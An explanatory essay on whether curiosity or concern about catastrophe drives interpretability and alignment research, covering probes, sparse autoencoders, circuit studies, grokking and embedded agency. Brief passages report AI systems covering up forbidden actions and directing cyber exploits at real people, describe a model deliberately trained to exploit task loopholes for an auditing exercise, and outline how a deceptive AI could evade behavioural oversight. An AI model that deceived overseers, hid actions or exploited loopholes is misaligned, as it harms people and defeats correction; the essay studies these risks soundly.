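# Scientific Curiosity as a Motive for Interpretability and Alignment Research

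## What interpretability and alignment research are, and two reasons to do them

Interpretability research tries to explain how a trained neural network produces its behaviour. Alignment research tries to make AI systems pursue what their designers or users intend. The two subjects overlap, and many people work on both. Some researchers are motivated by concern about risk. They fear that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe, and they want to make one less likely. Others are motivated by curiosity and want to understand these systems whether or not the answer has a use. Researchers disagree about how much it matters which motive is the main one. Direct evidence is thin, and consists mostly of what researchers say about themselves, histories of particular projects and informed impressions.

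### Inside a trained network

A neural network is a long calculation. A sentence or a picture enters as a list of numbers, passes through a stack of layers and leaves as another list of numbers. In a language model the final list gives the probability of each possible next word or word fragment. Many of the layers contain small units known as neurons. A neuron takes the numbers x₁, x₂ and so on that reach it, multiplies each by a number of its own, adds up the products together with a constant b, and puts the total through a simple function f:

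a = f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b)

The multipliers w are the weights. They stay fixed after training, and the largest models have trillions of them. The result a is the neuron's activation, which changes with the input. The weights are something like a circuit's wiring, and the activations are like the currents running through it at a given moment.

A neural network's weights begin as random numbers, and no engineer chooses their final values. A training program feeds the network an example, measures the error in the output, calculates which small change to each weight would have reduced the error, and makes those changes. It repeats this an enormous number of times. People choose the network's layout, the training rule and the data, but as Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) point out in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, they don't design the mechanisms that training produces.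 In his essay *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), Dario Amodei borrows a phrase from the interpretability researcher Chris Olah and describes such systems as "grown more than they are built". Developers can't predict exactly what will form, just as a gardener can't predict the exact shape of a plant. A food-delivery app, by contrast, lets its user tip the driver because somebody wrote the code for tipping.

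The builders of a network can see every number in it without knowing why it produced one word and not another. Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to find an explanation in those numbers. Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, gives some examples of success. In an early image network, researchers found a neuron that responded to cars and traced how it drew on other neurons that responded to wheels in the lower part of the picture. When a language model was asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, researchers could trace how activity representing Dallas triggered activity representing Texas, which together with "capital" led to "Austin".

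### Probes, steering and sparse autoencoders

A probe is a simple classifier that detects a property from a network's activations. A researcher might collect activations from a thousand harmful requests and a thousand harmless ones, then fit a formula, usually a weighted sum, that separates the two groups. If the probe works, the information is present at that point in the network, but the network may not use it. Neel Nanda, who leads the mechanistic interpretability team at Google DeepMind, told the careers organisation 80,000 Hours that probes are "really simple, really boring" and that they work.

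Steering changes a model's behaviour while it runs. If h is the list of activations at some layer, the researcher replaces it with h + αv, where v is a direction associated with some concept and α sets the strength. The best-known case is Golden Gate Claude, a version of an Anthropic model in which researchers turned up the activity associated with the Golden Gate Bridge. The model brought up the bridge in unrelated conversations and in a spaghetti recipe.

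The direction v has to come from somewhere, and one source is a sparse autoencoder (SAE). This tool answers to a difficulty that researchers met early: many neurons respond to several things that seem to have nothing to do with each other. The usual explanation is superposition, the idea that a network packs more concepts into a layer than the layer has neurons, so that each concept spreads over many neurons and each neuron serves many concepts. An SAE is a second, smaller piece of machine learning that tries to undo the packing. It rewrites the activations as a sum

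h ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₘdₘ

in which m is very large but only a few of the f's differ from zero for any one input. The hope is that each direction d then has a meaning. Anthropic's researchers, by Amodei's account, extracted more than 30 million such features from one medium-sized commercial model, among them a feature for "genres of music that express discontent", and suspected that even a small model might contain a billion or more concepts.

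Opinions of SAEs differ. *Explaining AI explainability* (2025), an interview with Nanda and his Google DeepMind colleague Been Kim, describes an experiment on one task, spotting harmful intent, in which the decades-old linear probe "worked dramatically better" than SAEs. *Circuits Updates* (2026), a collection of informal lab notes Anthropic published in June of that year, still considers SAEs a valuable tool, based on the experience of people who use them for other things. Newer methods, such as Anthropic's natural language autoencoders, do not use a dictionary of features and instead translate activations into ordinary sentences.

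Even the premise behind SAEs is now in doubt. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an October 2026 essay presented as a working hypothesis, Cammarata argues that researchers misread the classic evidence for superposition and that most neurons make sense as they stand. The standard example was a neuron that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Cammarata thinks it responds to a V shape that the two share (*Media Monitor*, 2026, relaying MIT Technology Review). Shone and Dunlap (2026) provide some practical support for working with single neurons. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, they used single neurons with no extra training to detect harmful text and to steer open models. The neurons steered about as well as trained methods did. As detectors, they generally beat keyword search but usually lost to classifiers trained on labelled examples.

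Researchers do not fully understand how AI models work. In a 2023 briefing to the US president, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz claimed that recent advances had "resolved" the opacity of AI models. Nanda replied that almost any machine learning researcher should have known this was false, according to *Do experts understand what’s going on inside AIs?*, a page that accompanies the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Three years later, expert opinion still varies widely. Cammarata writes that people can now understand most neurons even in models with trillions of weights. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that works on alignment theory, answered that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of top models, and Chris Potts of Stanford University called Cammarata's essay little more than a hunch. Cammarata's and Hilton's estimates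 may be closer than they look, because someone could know what activates each neuron and still understand very little of what billions of them compute together.

### Alignment and the fear of catastrophe

In the conference talk *Alignment and Interpretability*, Kim (2023) splits alignment into a technical question, how to encode values in an AI system, and a normative question about the values themselves. Most of the research in dispute here concerns the technical question. Some of it is mathematics about how goals, incentives and learning interact. Much of it is experimental, and interpretability can be a tool in those experiments. In one exercise that Amodei describes, a "red team" deliberately trained a fault into a model, such as a tendency to exploit loopholes in its tasks, and several "blue teams" had to find the fault. More than one succeeded, some with the help of interpretability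 tools.

People who fear a catastrophe reason roughly as Amodei does. Training selects for results, and nobody specifies the mechanisms that produce them, so a system could develop an ability to deceive people and an inclination to seek power without anyone intending it. Watching its behaviour is a poor safeguard, because a deceptive system's behaviour is misleading; Amodei compares it to finding terrorists by asking people whether they are terrorists. Meanwhile, the systems grow more capable every year and will soon be central to the economy and national security, with a great deal of freedom to act. If their makers still cannot see what goes on inside them by then, a hidden fault could do damage too great to undo. Interpretability therefore has to mature before the systems reach that point.

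Amodei conceded in the same essay that the case for worrying about deception and power-seeking then rested on "vague theoretical arguments", which some people found compelling and others laughable. Since then, *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026), written for Anthropic's interpretability team, has reported that Claude and other AI systems have directed cyber exploits at real people and systems and have tried to cover up actions that their rules forbade. These documented cases make the early steps of the argument hard to dismiss, but the step from such incidents to a catastrophe is still an inference.

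### Curiosity

Curiosity is a reason to do this research that doesn't depend on such a forecast. Neural networks translate, write programs and recognise faces, and nobody could write down how they do most of what they do. An experimenter can record every activation in a network, then run the same input again under identical conditions with one neuron switched off, which is impossible with a living brain. People who want to know what memory or reasoning consists of may be drawn to the field for this reason. David Bau, a computer scientist at Northeastern University, has defended research motivated by this kind of curiosity. Alignment theory also attracts people with mathematical or philosophical interests, because it involves working out what it means for a machine to have a goal at all.

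Amodei's own reasons are the ones in the previous paragraphs, but he appeals to curiosity when recruiting researchers. In his essay, he tells academics that interpretability has "the flavor of basic science" and that much of it can be done without huge computers. He says neuroscientists should consider the field because data is much easier to collect from artificial networks than from brains. He also admits that the field's discoveries, "while scientifically impressive", do not by themselves show how to reduce the risks. Researchers could identify every concept in a model and still have no use for the results.

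### Motive, justification and effect

Debates about curiosity tend to conflate a researcher's motive, the justification that a paper or grant application gives for the work, and the work's effect. Suppose a doctoral student studies how a small language model keeps track of open brackets in code. Her motive is curiosity, and she would do the work without pay. When she applies to an AI safety fund, she justifies the work as a way to reduce risk, perhaps sincerely, because the same methods may one day reveal whether a model is concealing a plan. Two years after she publishes, an engineer at an AI company uses her result to make a coding model faster and cheaper, so the effect is a better commercial product.

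The reverse can happen just as easily. A researcher who is very worried about AI takeover might write up an experiment for a neuroscience journal as a contribution to the study of memory, and later find that auditors have built a safety test on it.

Each of the three also requires different evidence. A justification can be read directly, but learning the effect of a piece of work requires tracing who used it and for what. Motives are the hardest to establish, because the main source is the researcher, who may want funding or may not know their own motives. Much of the apparent evidence about motives is actually evidence about justifications. For instance, Anthropic's *Research* page describes its interpretability team as studying the inner workings of language models "as a foundation for AI safety". This explains why the company supports the team, but not why any member of it finds the work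 worth doing.

### The field's stated goals

Sharkey and colleagues give the fullest statement of what mechanistic interpretability is for. The group has nearly thirty members, from companies such as Anthropic and Google DeepMind, from nonprofits and from universities. Their practical goals are to monitor AI systems for unsafe internal processes, to control and predict the systems' behaviour, and to extract useful knowledge from them. They also hope to learn something about the nature of intelligence, which is a scientific goal. They conclude that the field should pursue both kinds of goal.

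They also acknowledge a complaint that the field's motivations are "diverse and occasionally discordant". The phrase predates the field in its present form. It comes from *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016), which surveyed the reasons machine learning papers gave for wanting interpretable models and found that some did not overlap at all. Lipton was comparing the justifications given in papers, which may differ from the researchers' own motives. The review by Sharkey and colleagues also can't settle what its signatories want. Bau, Nanda and Lindsey all signed it, but that doesn't show that they want the same thing from the work. Within the year, Nanda's team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it had turned from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems chosen for their bearing on safety.

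In *Explaining AI explainability*, Nanda discusses motives more directly and separates those that the review lists together. One is the safety of future, very powerful systems, including whether people will be able to control them, which Nanda gives as the reason for his own work. Another is the harm that present systems do, for example through biased decisions. The third is pure science, the wish to uncover the nature of intelligence by studying AI models. Kim and Nanda also agree that part of their research is meant to give ordinary users more power over the systems they deal with, which doesn't fit exactly under any of the three. This testimony comes from two prominent people at one company, so it shows that researchers in the field recognise the motives as distinct, but it doesn't show how common each one is. Practical motives also need not involve concern about catastrophe, since someone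 who works on biased lending decisions may never think about AI takeover.

### Where the positions part

People who defend curiosity, people who would choose research by its effect on risk, and people who think the two belong together could all accept most of this. They disagree about questions that are harder to settle. One is whether anyone, including the researcher, can tell which motive is behind a given project. Another is whether the motives, if they do differ, lead people to different problems or to the same problems under different descriptions. A researcher who mainly wants to understand might insist on a more complete explanation than one who needs a working tool by next year, or might accept an elegant explanation that has not been tested in practice. Anyone can use the results of curiosity-driven research, so it also matters whether they help people trying to oversee AI systems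 more than people trying to make those systems more powerful.

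## The case for studying neural networks as a natural science

Some researchers think trained neural networks deserve study for the same reasons as cells or stars. They argue that training produces structure nobody designed, that researchers can investigate this structure by experiment, and that understanding it would be worthwhile even if it had no engineering use. Experiments can't settle whether such understanding is valuable in itself, but they can test whether networks contain structure orderly enough to discover. The evidence that they do comes mostly from detailed case studies of particular networks.

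### A biology of networks

Olah, Cammarata and colleagues stated this view in its best-known form in *Zoom In* (2020). They pointed out that several sciences began when a new instrument revealed the world in finer detail, as the microscope did for biology. They proposed to spend "thousands of hours tracing through every neuron and its connections" and see what picture emerged, whereas most interpretability research at the time looked for a simple explanation of a whole network's behaviour.

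The researchers studied InceptionV1, a network that recognises objects in photographs. In an early layer they found families of neurons that responded to curves, and each neuron in a family responded most strongly to a different orientation. They tested this interpretation in several ways. When they generated images to excite one of these neurons as strongly as possible, they got curves. When they rotated a picture that excited one neuron, that neuron gradually stopped responding and the one for the next orientation started. Finally, they set the weights of a replacement circuit by hand, using only their understanding of how curve detection worked, and it behaved much like the original.

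Deeper in the network they found a circuit for dog heads. It processed left-facing and right-facing heads along separate, mirrored paths that inhibited each other, then joined the paths in neurons that responded to both orientations. The network could have used a cruder method and responded to any jumble of eyes, fur and snout. The group had expected a mess and was surprised to find this much order.

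Olah and colleagues drew three claims from such cases, modelled on the biologist Theodor Schwann's three claims about cells in 1839. The first was that features are the basic units of a network. A feature is a direction in a layer's activations, often just a single neuron, that responds to something meaningful. The second was that weights connect features into circuits, and that people can read algorithms off them. The third, universality, was that similar features and circuits form in different networks. Schwann's third claim, about how cells form, turned out to be "horribly wrong", and Olah and colleagues acknowledged that one of theirs might also be wrong.

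The group also proposed borrowing a standard from natural science and judging interpretability research by whether its statements about a network are true. Machine learning researchers tended to want benchmarks, and researchers who study how people use computers wanted user studies, both of which measure whether a method is useful. Someone who understands a circuit should be able to predict what will happen when an experimenter edits its weights, so an experiment can show that a claim about the circuit is wrong. The drawback is that such claims cover very little of the whole network's behaviour. The group hoped that, with enough effort, researchers could build the large statements out of the small ones. Some colleagues worried that the work looked too qualitative to be science, and the group replied that the discovery of cells was qualitative too.

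According to a forum post introducing the essay *Zoom In*, Olah believes that machine learning should seek understanding "first and foremost", as the natural sciences do. Olah is also concerned about the risks of AI, but the essay's argument doesn't depend on that concern.

### What became of the three claims

The claim about features has had the most complicated history. *Zoom In* already showed that neurons with several unrelated meanings make a network's connections hard to interpret. If a neuron with five meanings feeds another neuron with five meanings, the connection between them has twenty-five possible readings. The essay attributed the problem to superposition and gave one circuit as an example. In that circuit, a neuron that detected cars seemed to pass its signal to neurons in the next layer that mainly detected dogs, which would work as long as cars and dogs seldom appeared in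 the same picture.

This view shaped years of research. Anthropic's *Transformer Circuits Thread* includes papers on toy models of superposition in 2022 and on sparse autoencoders for a one-layer model in 2023 and for Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model, in 2024.

Cammarata, who found the car circuit with Olah in 2019, now thinks they got it wrong. If the network were storing the car signal among the dog neurons, some later neuron should recover it, and none does. It was also the only circuit of this kind that Cammarata saw, and as far as he knows, nobody has published another. *Zoom In* said that its most famous mixed neuron did not respond to "some commonality of cars and cat faces", but Cammarata, who co-wrote the paper, now believes it does. When he trained a version of InceptionV1 with later improvements in network design, keeping its size and data the same, 99 to 100% of the neurons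 in the last layer were easy to interpret, compared with almost none in the original.

The corresponding figures for language models are rougher. In preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open-weight model, Cammarata estimates that about 90% of neuron "poles" (a neuron's positive and negative activations, counted separately) have one main function and that 2 to 4% remain unexplained. In 2023, his project at OpenAI found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. Much of the difference comes from better tools and different models, and Cammarata warns that the new figure depends on the threshold for counting weak activations.

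Other groups have tested parts of the idea. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that a language model's own neurons describe its activity as sparsely as the features of an SAE do, and used neurons directly to trace circuits. inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, measured how many neurons 23 open models need for each word fragment to keep their predictions almost unchanged. Among Google's Gemma 3 models, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest to 21.5% in the largest, but the number of neurons needed rose about twentyfold. An explanation of one prediction may therefore get longer as models grow, even if every neuron in it makes sense. Both studies measure how many neurons an explanation has to mention, not whether those neurons mean anything to a person.

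Superposition may also survive in the residual stream, the running list of numbers that each layer reads from and adds to. Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects something like it there but not in the neurons. She argues that packing too many features together would fill the computation with noise from interference, but the question is still open.

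The claim about circuits has held up in that researchers keep finding them, including in commercial language models. One example is the path from Dallas through Texas to Austin. Nobody has combined these circuits into an account of a whole large model.

Universality had the least support at first. Olah and colleagues had found curve detectors in four families of image networks but called this evidence anecdotal. If the claim were true, researchers could compile something like a periodic table of visual features and use it on every new model. If it were mostly false, they would have to focus on a few important models and, in the essay's words, "hope they stop changing every year". The clearest tests came later, from networks that do arithmetic.

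### Bau, Galileo and a second example of thinking

By the end of 2025, supporters of the scientific view were on the defensive. Google DeepMind's team had just announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it was turning away from ambitious reverse-engineering. A workshop at NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference, asked David Bau for his opinion of the announcement. His reply became the essay *In Defense of Curiosity* (2025).

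Bau divides his laboratory's research into three views. In the adversarial view, which he considers the most pragmatic, interpretability serves as a lie detector. A model's output can differ from what the model represents internally, and finding the gap requires looking inside. The empowerment view starts from the worry that people may stop knowing and thinking about things once machines do it for them. Unlike most machine learning, which makes AI smarter, this kind of interpretability tries to make people smarter, for instance by teaching them something a model has learned that no human knew. In the scientific view, researchers ask what thinking, belief and meaning are. Bau's examples include studies of where a language model stores facts, how it represents a function, and whether it represents meaning independently of any one language.

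In the essay, Bau defends the scientific view, but he calls empowerment "the most important category of interpretability research" and says the field does too little of it. He is therefore arguing that curiosity deserves a place alongside practical aims.

Most of the defence is a story about glass. By 1600 the glassmakers of Murano, near Venice, had turned a decorative craft into a medical one by grinding lenses for spectacles. In 1608 a Dutch spectacle-maker combined lenses into a spyglass. Galileo heard of it the next year, built his own, and raised the magnification from three times to twenty. From a bell tower he showed the Venetian senators ships fifty miles away, and they doubled his salary because the instrument had obvious military value. Then he pointed it at the night sky, where it had no military use. "Galileo was just curious", Bau writes. He saw a great deal of evidence that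 nobody had been looking for, including moons orbiting Jupiter, and it helped overturn the belief that the Earth was the centre of the universe.

A reader, Davi, objected in the comments that Galileo's curiosity was not idle, since he had grappled for years with the great questions of his time and hoped the telescope would help answer them. Bau agreed the next day. "Some questions are more important than others", he wrote, and edited a paragraph to explain that Copernicus had proposed a moving Earth sixty years earlier and that Galileo found the idea compelling.

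The corrected story still supports research without a foreseeable use, since Galileo had no practical reason to look at Jupiter. But it doesn't support looking at whatever seems interesting, because he already had a theory at stake and a fair idea of what would count for or against it. Even this narrower lesson rests on one episode, which people remember because it succeeded, so it doesn't show how often curious observers found nothing. Another commenter, Dan, added a reason why the questions are attractive now. People take up a question when they can see a way to make clear progress on it, and questions about thinking have long lacked one.

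Bau argues that for most of history, humans were the only clear example of rational thought, so philosophers could treat thinking and being human as nearly the same thing. He says AI provides "a second example of intelligence", which researchers can take apart while inspecting every calculation and every moment of its learning. Comparing the two could help show which features of human thought any thinker would need and which are accidents of human biology, a distinction that is hard to draw from a single example.

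How much a second example of thought can show depends on how independent it is of the first. Language models learn from human writing, so a similarity between a model and a person may come from the training data and reveal nothing about thought in general. Bau also writes that thinking machines disprove Aristotle and Descartes. This assumes that what the machines do counts as thinking, which is one of the questions he wants the research to answer.

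### Aliens made of mathematics

In *Been Kim*, a short essay looking ahead to 2023, Kim had already argued for "studying AI models as targets of scientific inquiry". She started with the many tools researchers had built to explain a network's decision about a picture by marking the pixels that mattered most. Some of them produced indistinguishable explanations for a trained network and an untrained one whose weights were still random. Kim blamed the habit of building tools by intuition and trial and error, without knowing much about the networks they were meant to explain.

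Kim compared AI models to "complex aliens" and suggested studying them in the ways that other disciplines study people. Researchers can observe models from a distance, run controlled experiments on them, or intervene on their internals. A team at the University of Tübingen, for example, found that image networks rely more on texture than on shape. If a tool highlights the outline of an elephant, someone who knows this will suspect that the network was responding to the skin and that the highlighted outline is misleading. The basic finding is useful here because it corrects a tool. Kim's essay recommends science and engineering together, so it supports studying networks as natural objects but not treating usefulness as irrelevant.

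The comparison with aliens leaves out that neural networks are artificial, because people make them, and formal, because each is a mathematical function. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) put these odd features at the centre of *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, where they call interpretability "the Strange Science". Mathematicians normally study formal objects by proving theorems, but interpretability researchers mostly run experiments, make conjectures and try to refute them, as a biologist would.

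Ayonrinde and Jaburi compare an interpretability researcher's access to a neural network with the access a physicist would have if they could see every particle and move each atom at will. Interpretability researchers start with all of the mathematics and need observations to make sense of it, whereas real physicists have to look for the mathematics behind their observations.

Two of the paper's distinctions help in judging the experiments below. An explanation may predict a network's outputs correctly and still be wrong about how the network produces them, so Ayonrinde and Jaburi ask that each step of the explanation match the network's activations at the corresponding layer. They also argue that a successful probe is not enough to establish a representation. The network must also use the information, and an experimenter must be able to make the network mistake one thing for another by changing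 that information.

They concede that what counts as a good explanation depends partly on its purpose. Someone who wants a guarantee about a safety-critical system needs more precision than someone who wants to steer a model roughly, and they list scientific curiosity as another purpose with its own needs. They also state an assumption that the whole enterprise depends on, the Principle of Explanatory Optimism, which holds that people can understand the algorithms a network learns when it generalises, meaning it succeeds on cases it never saw in training. They present this as a conjecture, and no proof rules out a network whose workings are orderly but too complicated for anyone to understand.

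### How a small network learned to add

The best evidence that the conjecture is at least sometimes true comes from a very small network. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer, a miniature of the kind of network behind today's language models, to add numbers modulo 113. In modular addition, the sum starts again from 0 whenever it reaches the modulus, like the hours on a clock. Modulo 5, for instance, 2 + 4 = 1.

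The network was given no method for doing this, only the right answers for 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers a and b, with each number represented by an arbitrary symbol. The researchers found waves in the trained weights. The network had learned to turn addition into rotation, in the following steps.

The network first places each number on a circle. It gives the number a the angle 2πka/p, where k is a whole number called the frequency, and stores that angle as a cosine and a sine. It does the same for b.

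Next it combines the two angles into the angle for a + b. School trigonometry provides the rule:

cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y

sin(x + y) = sin x cos y + cos x sin y

Then it gives every candidate answer c a score by rotating back through the angle for c:

score(c) = cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p)

If c is the right answer, a + b − c is either 0 or p, so the angle is a whole number of turns and the cosine is 1, its maximum. Any other c leaves a fraction of a turn, so the score is lower.

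When p = 5, k = 1, a = 2 and b = 4, the number 2 sits at 144 degrees and 4 sits at 288 degrees. These angles add up to 432 degrees, which is one full turn plus 72 degrees, the position of the number 1. The scores in the first row of the table peak at 1. The second row repeats the calculation with k = 2.

| Candidate answer c | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score with k = 1 | 0.31 | 1 | 0.31 | −0.81 | −0.81 |
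| Score with k = 2 | −0.81 | 1 | −0.81 | 0.31 | 0.31 |
| Sum | −0.50 | 2 | −0.50 | −0.50 | −0.50 |

Using more than one wave helps a network separate the right answer from the wrong ones. Every wave peaks at the right answer, but different waves give high scores to different wrong answers, so the errors cancel in the sum. Extra waves matter much more when p = 113, because the best wrong answer on a single wave scores 0.998, almost as high as the right one. The network in the main experiment used five frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52.

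Nanda and colleagues checked the trigonometric explanation against the network in detail. The signals inside the network matched the predicted waves at each stage, which is the step-by-step agreement that Ayonrinde and Jaburi ask for. A weighted sum of just five cosine terms accounted for 95% of the variation in the network's roughly 1.4 million output scores across all possible questions. Removing the five frequencies reduced performance to the level of guessing, while removing the other 95% of frequencies improved it slightly.

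The explanation also solved the puzzle of why networks trained on this task show "grokking", in which they quickly memorise the training examples, fail on everything else for a long time, and then rather abruptly get everything right. In this case the change came after about 10,000 passes through the data. Because Nanda and colleagues knew which waves to look for, they could measure throughout training how well the network would do with only those waves, and how well without them. Both measures changed smoothly before the jump. The network first memorised the examples, then slowly built the wave mechanism alongside the memorised answers. Test accuracy jumped only in a later phase, when weight decay, which pushes weights to be smaller during training, removed the memorised answers.

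This explanation is among the most complete ever given of a neural network. However, the network has only one layer, and its task has a tidy mathematical structure that the researchers already understood. Critics of toy models doubt that such success carries over to systems in practical use.

### Different networks, different circuits

Modular addition also let researchers test universality by training the same kind of network many times and comparing the results. The results were evidence against the strong form of the claim. A later group found a second method in some transformers, which it called "Pizza" to distinguish it from the "Clock" method above. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) reviews further differences. Changing the training settings can lead a network to learn a different circuit. Simple one-layer networks without attention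 used as many frequencies as the problem allows, which would be 56 for a modulus of 113, while one-layer transformers used far fewer.

The same paper proposes that a single abstract algorithm nevertheless underlies these circuits. If so, universality would hold for the algorithm but not for the circuits that implement it. That would be a weaker result than the periodic table Olah and colleagues imagined, because researchers would know what to look for in a new network but would still have to find it each time.

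### Arithmetic and counting in language models

Research on larger models has partly answered the worry about toy models. In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) studied how three language models add two numbers from 0 to 99 in ordinary arithmetic. The models had six to eight billion weights and had learned to add as a by-product of learning to predict text. They represented each number on a helix, a curve that winds as it climbs. The height tracks the size of the number, and the winding repeats every 2, 5, 10 and 100 steps, which suits a decimal system. A period of 10 tracks the last digit, and a period of 2 separates odd from even.

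To test whether the models use the helix, Kantamneni and Tegmark gave GPT-J a sum with the wrong first number, then replaced its internal representation of that number with the point for the correct number on their fitted helix. This raised the score of the correct answer by 7.21. Inserting the model's real activations for the correct number raised it by 8.34, and inserting a general-purpose statistical summary of the same size as the helix raised it by 6.13. They concluded that the models add by a version of the Clock method. Attention carries the two numbers to the end of the question, middle layers combine their helices into the helix for the sum, and later layers read off the answer.

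The helix did worse than the statistical summary on integer division, multiplication by 1.5 and a simple equation, so number representations probably contain structure that the helix misses. Another group has argued that language models do arithmetic with a collection of rules of thumb, each carried by particular neurons, rather than a single algorithm. GPT-J gets only about 80% of these sums right. Still, the researchers learned from the toy network which shapes to look for in models thousands of times larger.

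*When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2026) examines a task that a language model learned from documents with a fixed line width. To predict the next character correctly in such text, the model has to work out when the line will break, but it receives the text as a list of code numbers that doesn't show the margin. If the limit is 50 characters and the current line has 42, the word "tin" and the space before it fit, bringing the line to 46, but "aluminum" would bring it to 51, so the line has to break first.

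The group, which included Olah, worked out how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial Anthropic model, solves this problem. The model represents the number of characters so far as a position along a curve that twists through six dimensions. A straight line would leave neighbouring counts too close together to tell apart, and a separate dimension for each count would require too many dimensions. Ten features cover the curve, each active over a range of counts. Gurnee and colleagues liken them to the curve detectors of 2020 and to place cells, the neurons in a mammal's brain that respond when it is in a particular place. The ranges widen as the counts get larger, as they do in animals' perception of number.

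The model represents the line width on a similar curve. Parts of its attention mechanism rotate one curve against the other so that they align when the end of the line is a certain distance away. Several of these parts, set to different distances, give a precise estimate of the room left, which the model compares with the length of the next word. When the researchers overwrote the count with a different one, the model broke its lines in different places. When they deleted the six dimensions, it lost most of its ability to predict line breaks and little else. They also found "visual illusions", sequences of characters that disrupt the count.

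The group's experience with probes supports the scientific view that understanding a model matters more than merely detecting what it represents. A linear probe could predict the character count almost perfectly (R² = 0.985). Anyone who stopped there might have wrongly concluded that the model stores the count along a straight line. The group had begun with probes but made little progress, because they were training them to find quantities that the model doesn't represent cleanly. They learned what to measure only after tracing features through the model.

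Gurnee and colleagues spent months studying line breaks, and describing the geometry took much of the researchers' time. It was feasible because they were studying a known quantity that runs along a scale, and they expect more complex concepts to be much harder. They also suspect that the mechanism was so clear because the model is very good at the task. They suggest that researchers study what models do naturally rather than problems chosen for their theoretical interest, which is a mild criticism of one kind of curiosity.

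*Repeated-Token Counting Reveals a Dissociation Between Representations and Outputs* (2026) examined why publicly released language models miscount a repeated item in a list. It found that the models contain a usable representation of the count, but the answer doesn't reflect it because of a fault in how information is routed to the output. Testing only the models' answers would have revealed the errors but not their cause.

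## The case for alignment problems as puzzles worth solving in themselves

Curiosity also draws people to the theory of alignment, much of which they can study without a neural network. The best-known statement of its appeal comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has long worked on AI risk. In 2018, MIRI researchers Scott Garrabrant and Abram Demski published a series of posts on what they called embedded agency, the study of reasoning machines that are part of the world they reason about. The last post, *Embedded Curiosities*, presents the problems "as an intellectual puzzle, and not as an instrumental strategy" for making AI safe.

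*Embedded Agency* (2019), the article version of the series, introduces the subject with two characters. Alexei is playing a video game. He sees only the screen, acts only through the controller, and is clever enough to hold the whole game in his head. He treats the game as a function from button presses to pictures and looks for the presses that give the best result. Emmy is playing real life. She is made of the same stuff as her surroundings and is smaller than they are, so she can't store a detailed model of them. She will take only one action in the end, and that action is part of the world she is trying to predict.

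Researchers have a good theory of Alexei. In Marcus Hutter's AIXI model, an agent considers every environment a computer could simulate, weighs each against what it has observed, and picks the action with the highest expected reward. But no computer could run AIXI, so the agent could not exist inside any of the environments it considers. Nobody has a comparable theory of Emmy. It would have to explain how she chooses, how she models a world too big for her mind, how she could trust a successor more intelligent than herself, and how she keeps parts of herself from pursuing their own goals.

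### Five dollars or ten

Even an easy choice becomes difficult for an agent like Emmy. In the five-and-ten problem, an agent that cares only about money can take either a five-dollar bill or a ten-dollar bill.

A common way to compare two actions is to calculate the expected payoff given each of them, using the rule

P(outcome | action) = P(outcome and action) / P(action)

If the agent knows itself well enough to be certain that it will take the $10, it assigns probability 0 to taking the $5. The rule then divides by zero, so the agent can't calculate what would have happened if it had taken the $5.

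An agent that works with proofs instead of probabilities seems to avoid this trouble. Suppose it knows its own source code and the code of its universe, which simply pays out whatever the agent takes. Let A be the amount the agent takes and U the amount the universe pays, so that U always equals A. The agent runs this program:

1. Search for a proof of some statement of the form "if A = 5 then U = x, and if A = 10 then U = y", where x is greater than y.
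2. If the search succeeds, take $5.
3. If it fails, take $10.

If the search runs long enough, the agent always takes the $5. This happens even though the program looks safe, since $5 is not better than $10 and there should be no proof that it is.

The trouble starts with the meaning of "if" in formal logic. "If A = 10 then U = 0" is false only when A really is 10 and U is something other than 0. When A is not 10, the statement counts as true whatever it claims about U. Now take the following statement, P:

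if A = 5 then U = 5, and if A = 10 then U = 0

| What the agent does | "If A = 5 then U = 5" | "If A = 10 then U = 0" | P |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes $5 | True | True, because A is not 10 | True |
| Takes $10 | True, because A is not 5 | False, because U is 10 | False |

P is true exactly when the agent takes the $5. P also has the form the agent is searching for, with x = 5 and y = 0, so finding a proof of P would cause the agent to take the $5, which would make P true. The agent can work this out too, so it can prove "if P is provable, then P".

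Such a sentence seems harmless, since it only describes what would follow from a proof and doesn't supply one. But Löb's theorem, a result in logic from 1955, turns it into a proof. With □P standing for "P is provable", the theorem is:

if □P → P is provable, then P is provable

So P is provable. The agent finds the proof, concludes that taking $10 would yield nothing, and takes the $5. *Embedded Agency* calls this a spurious proof and says it "sounds circular, but sadly, is logically correct." Searching longer doesn't help, because it only makes the agent more likely to find the proof.

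The obvious repairs also fail or work only in part. The program above is biased because it takes the $5 if it finds a proof and the $10 otherwise. A fairer agent would search for any proof about the payoffs, starting with the shortest, and take the action with the higher proven payoff. In this simple universe it would take the $10, because the genuine proof is very short. But if the universe's code is made more complicated without changing what it does, the genuine proof gets longer while the spurious one barely does, so the agent finds the spurious one first.

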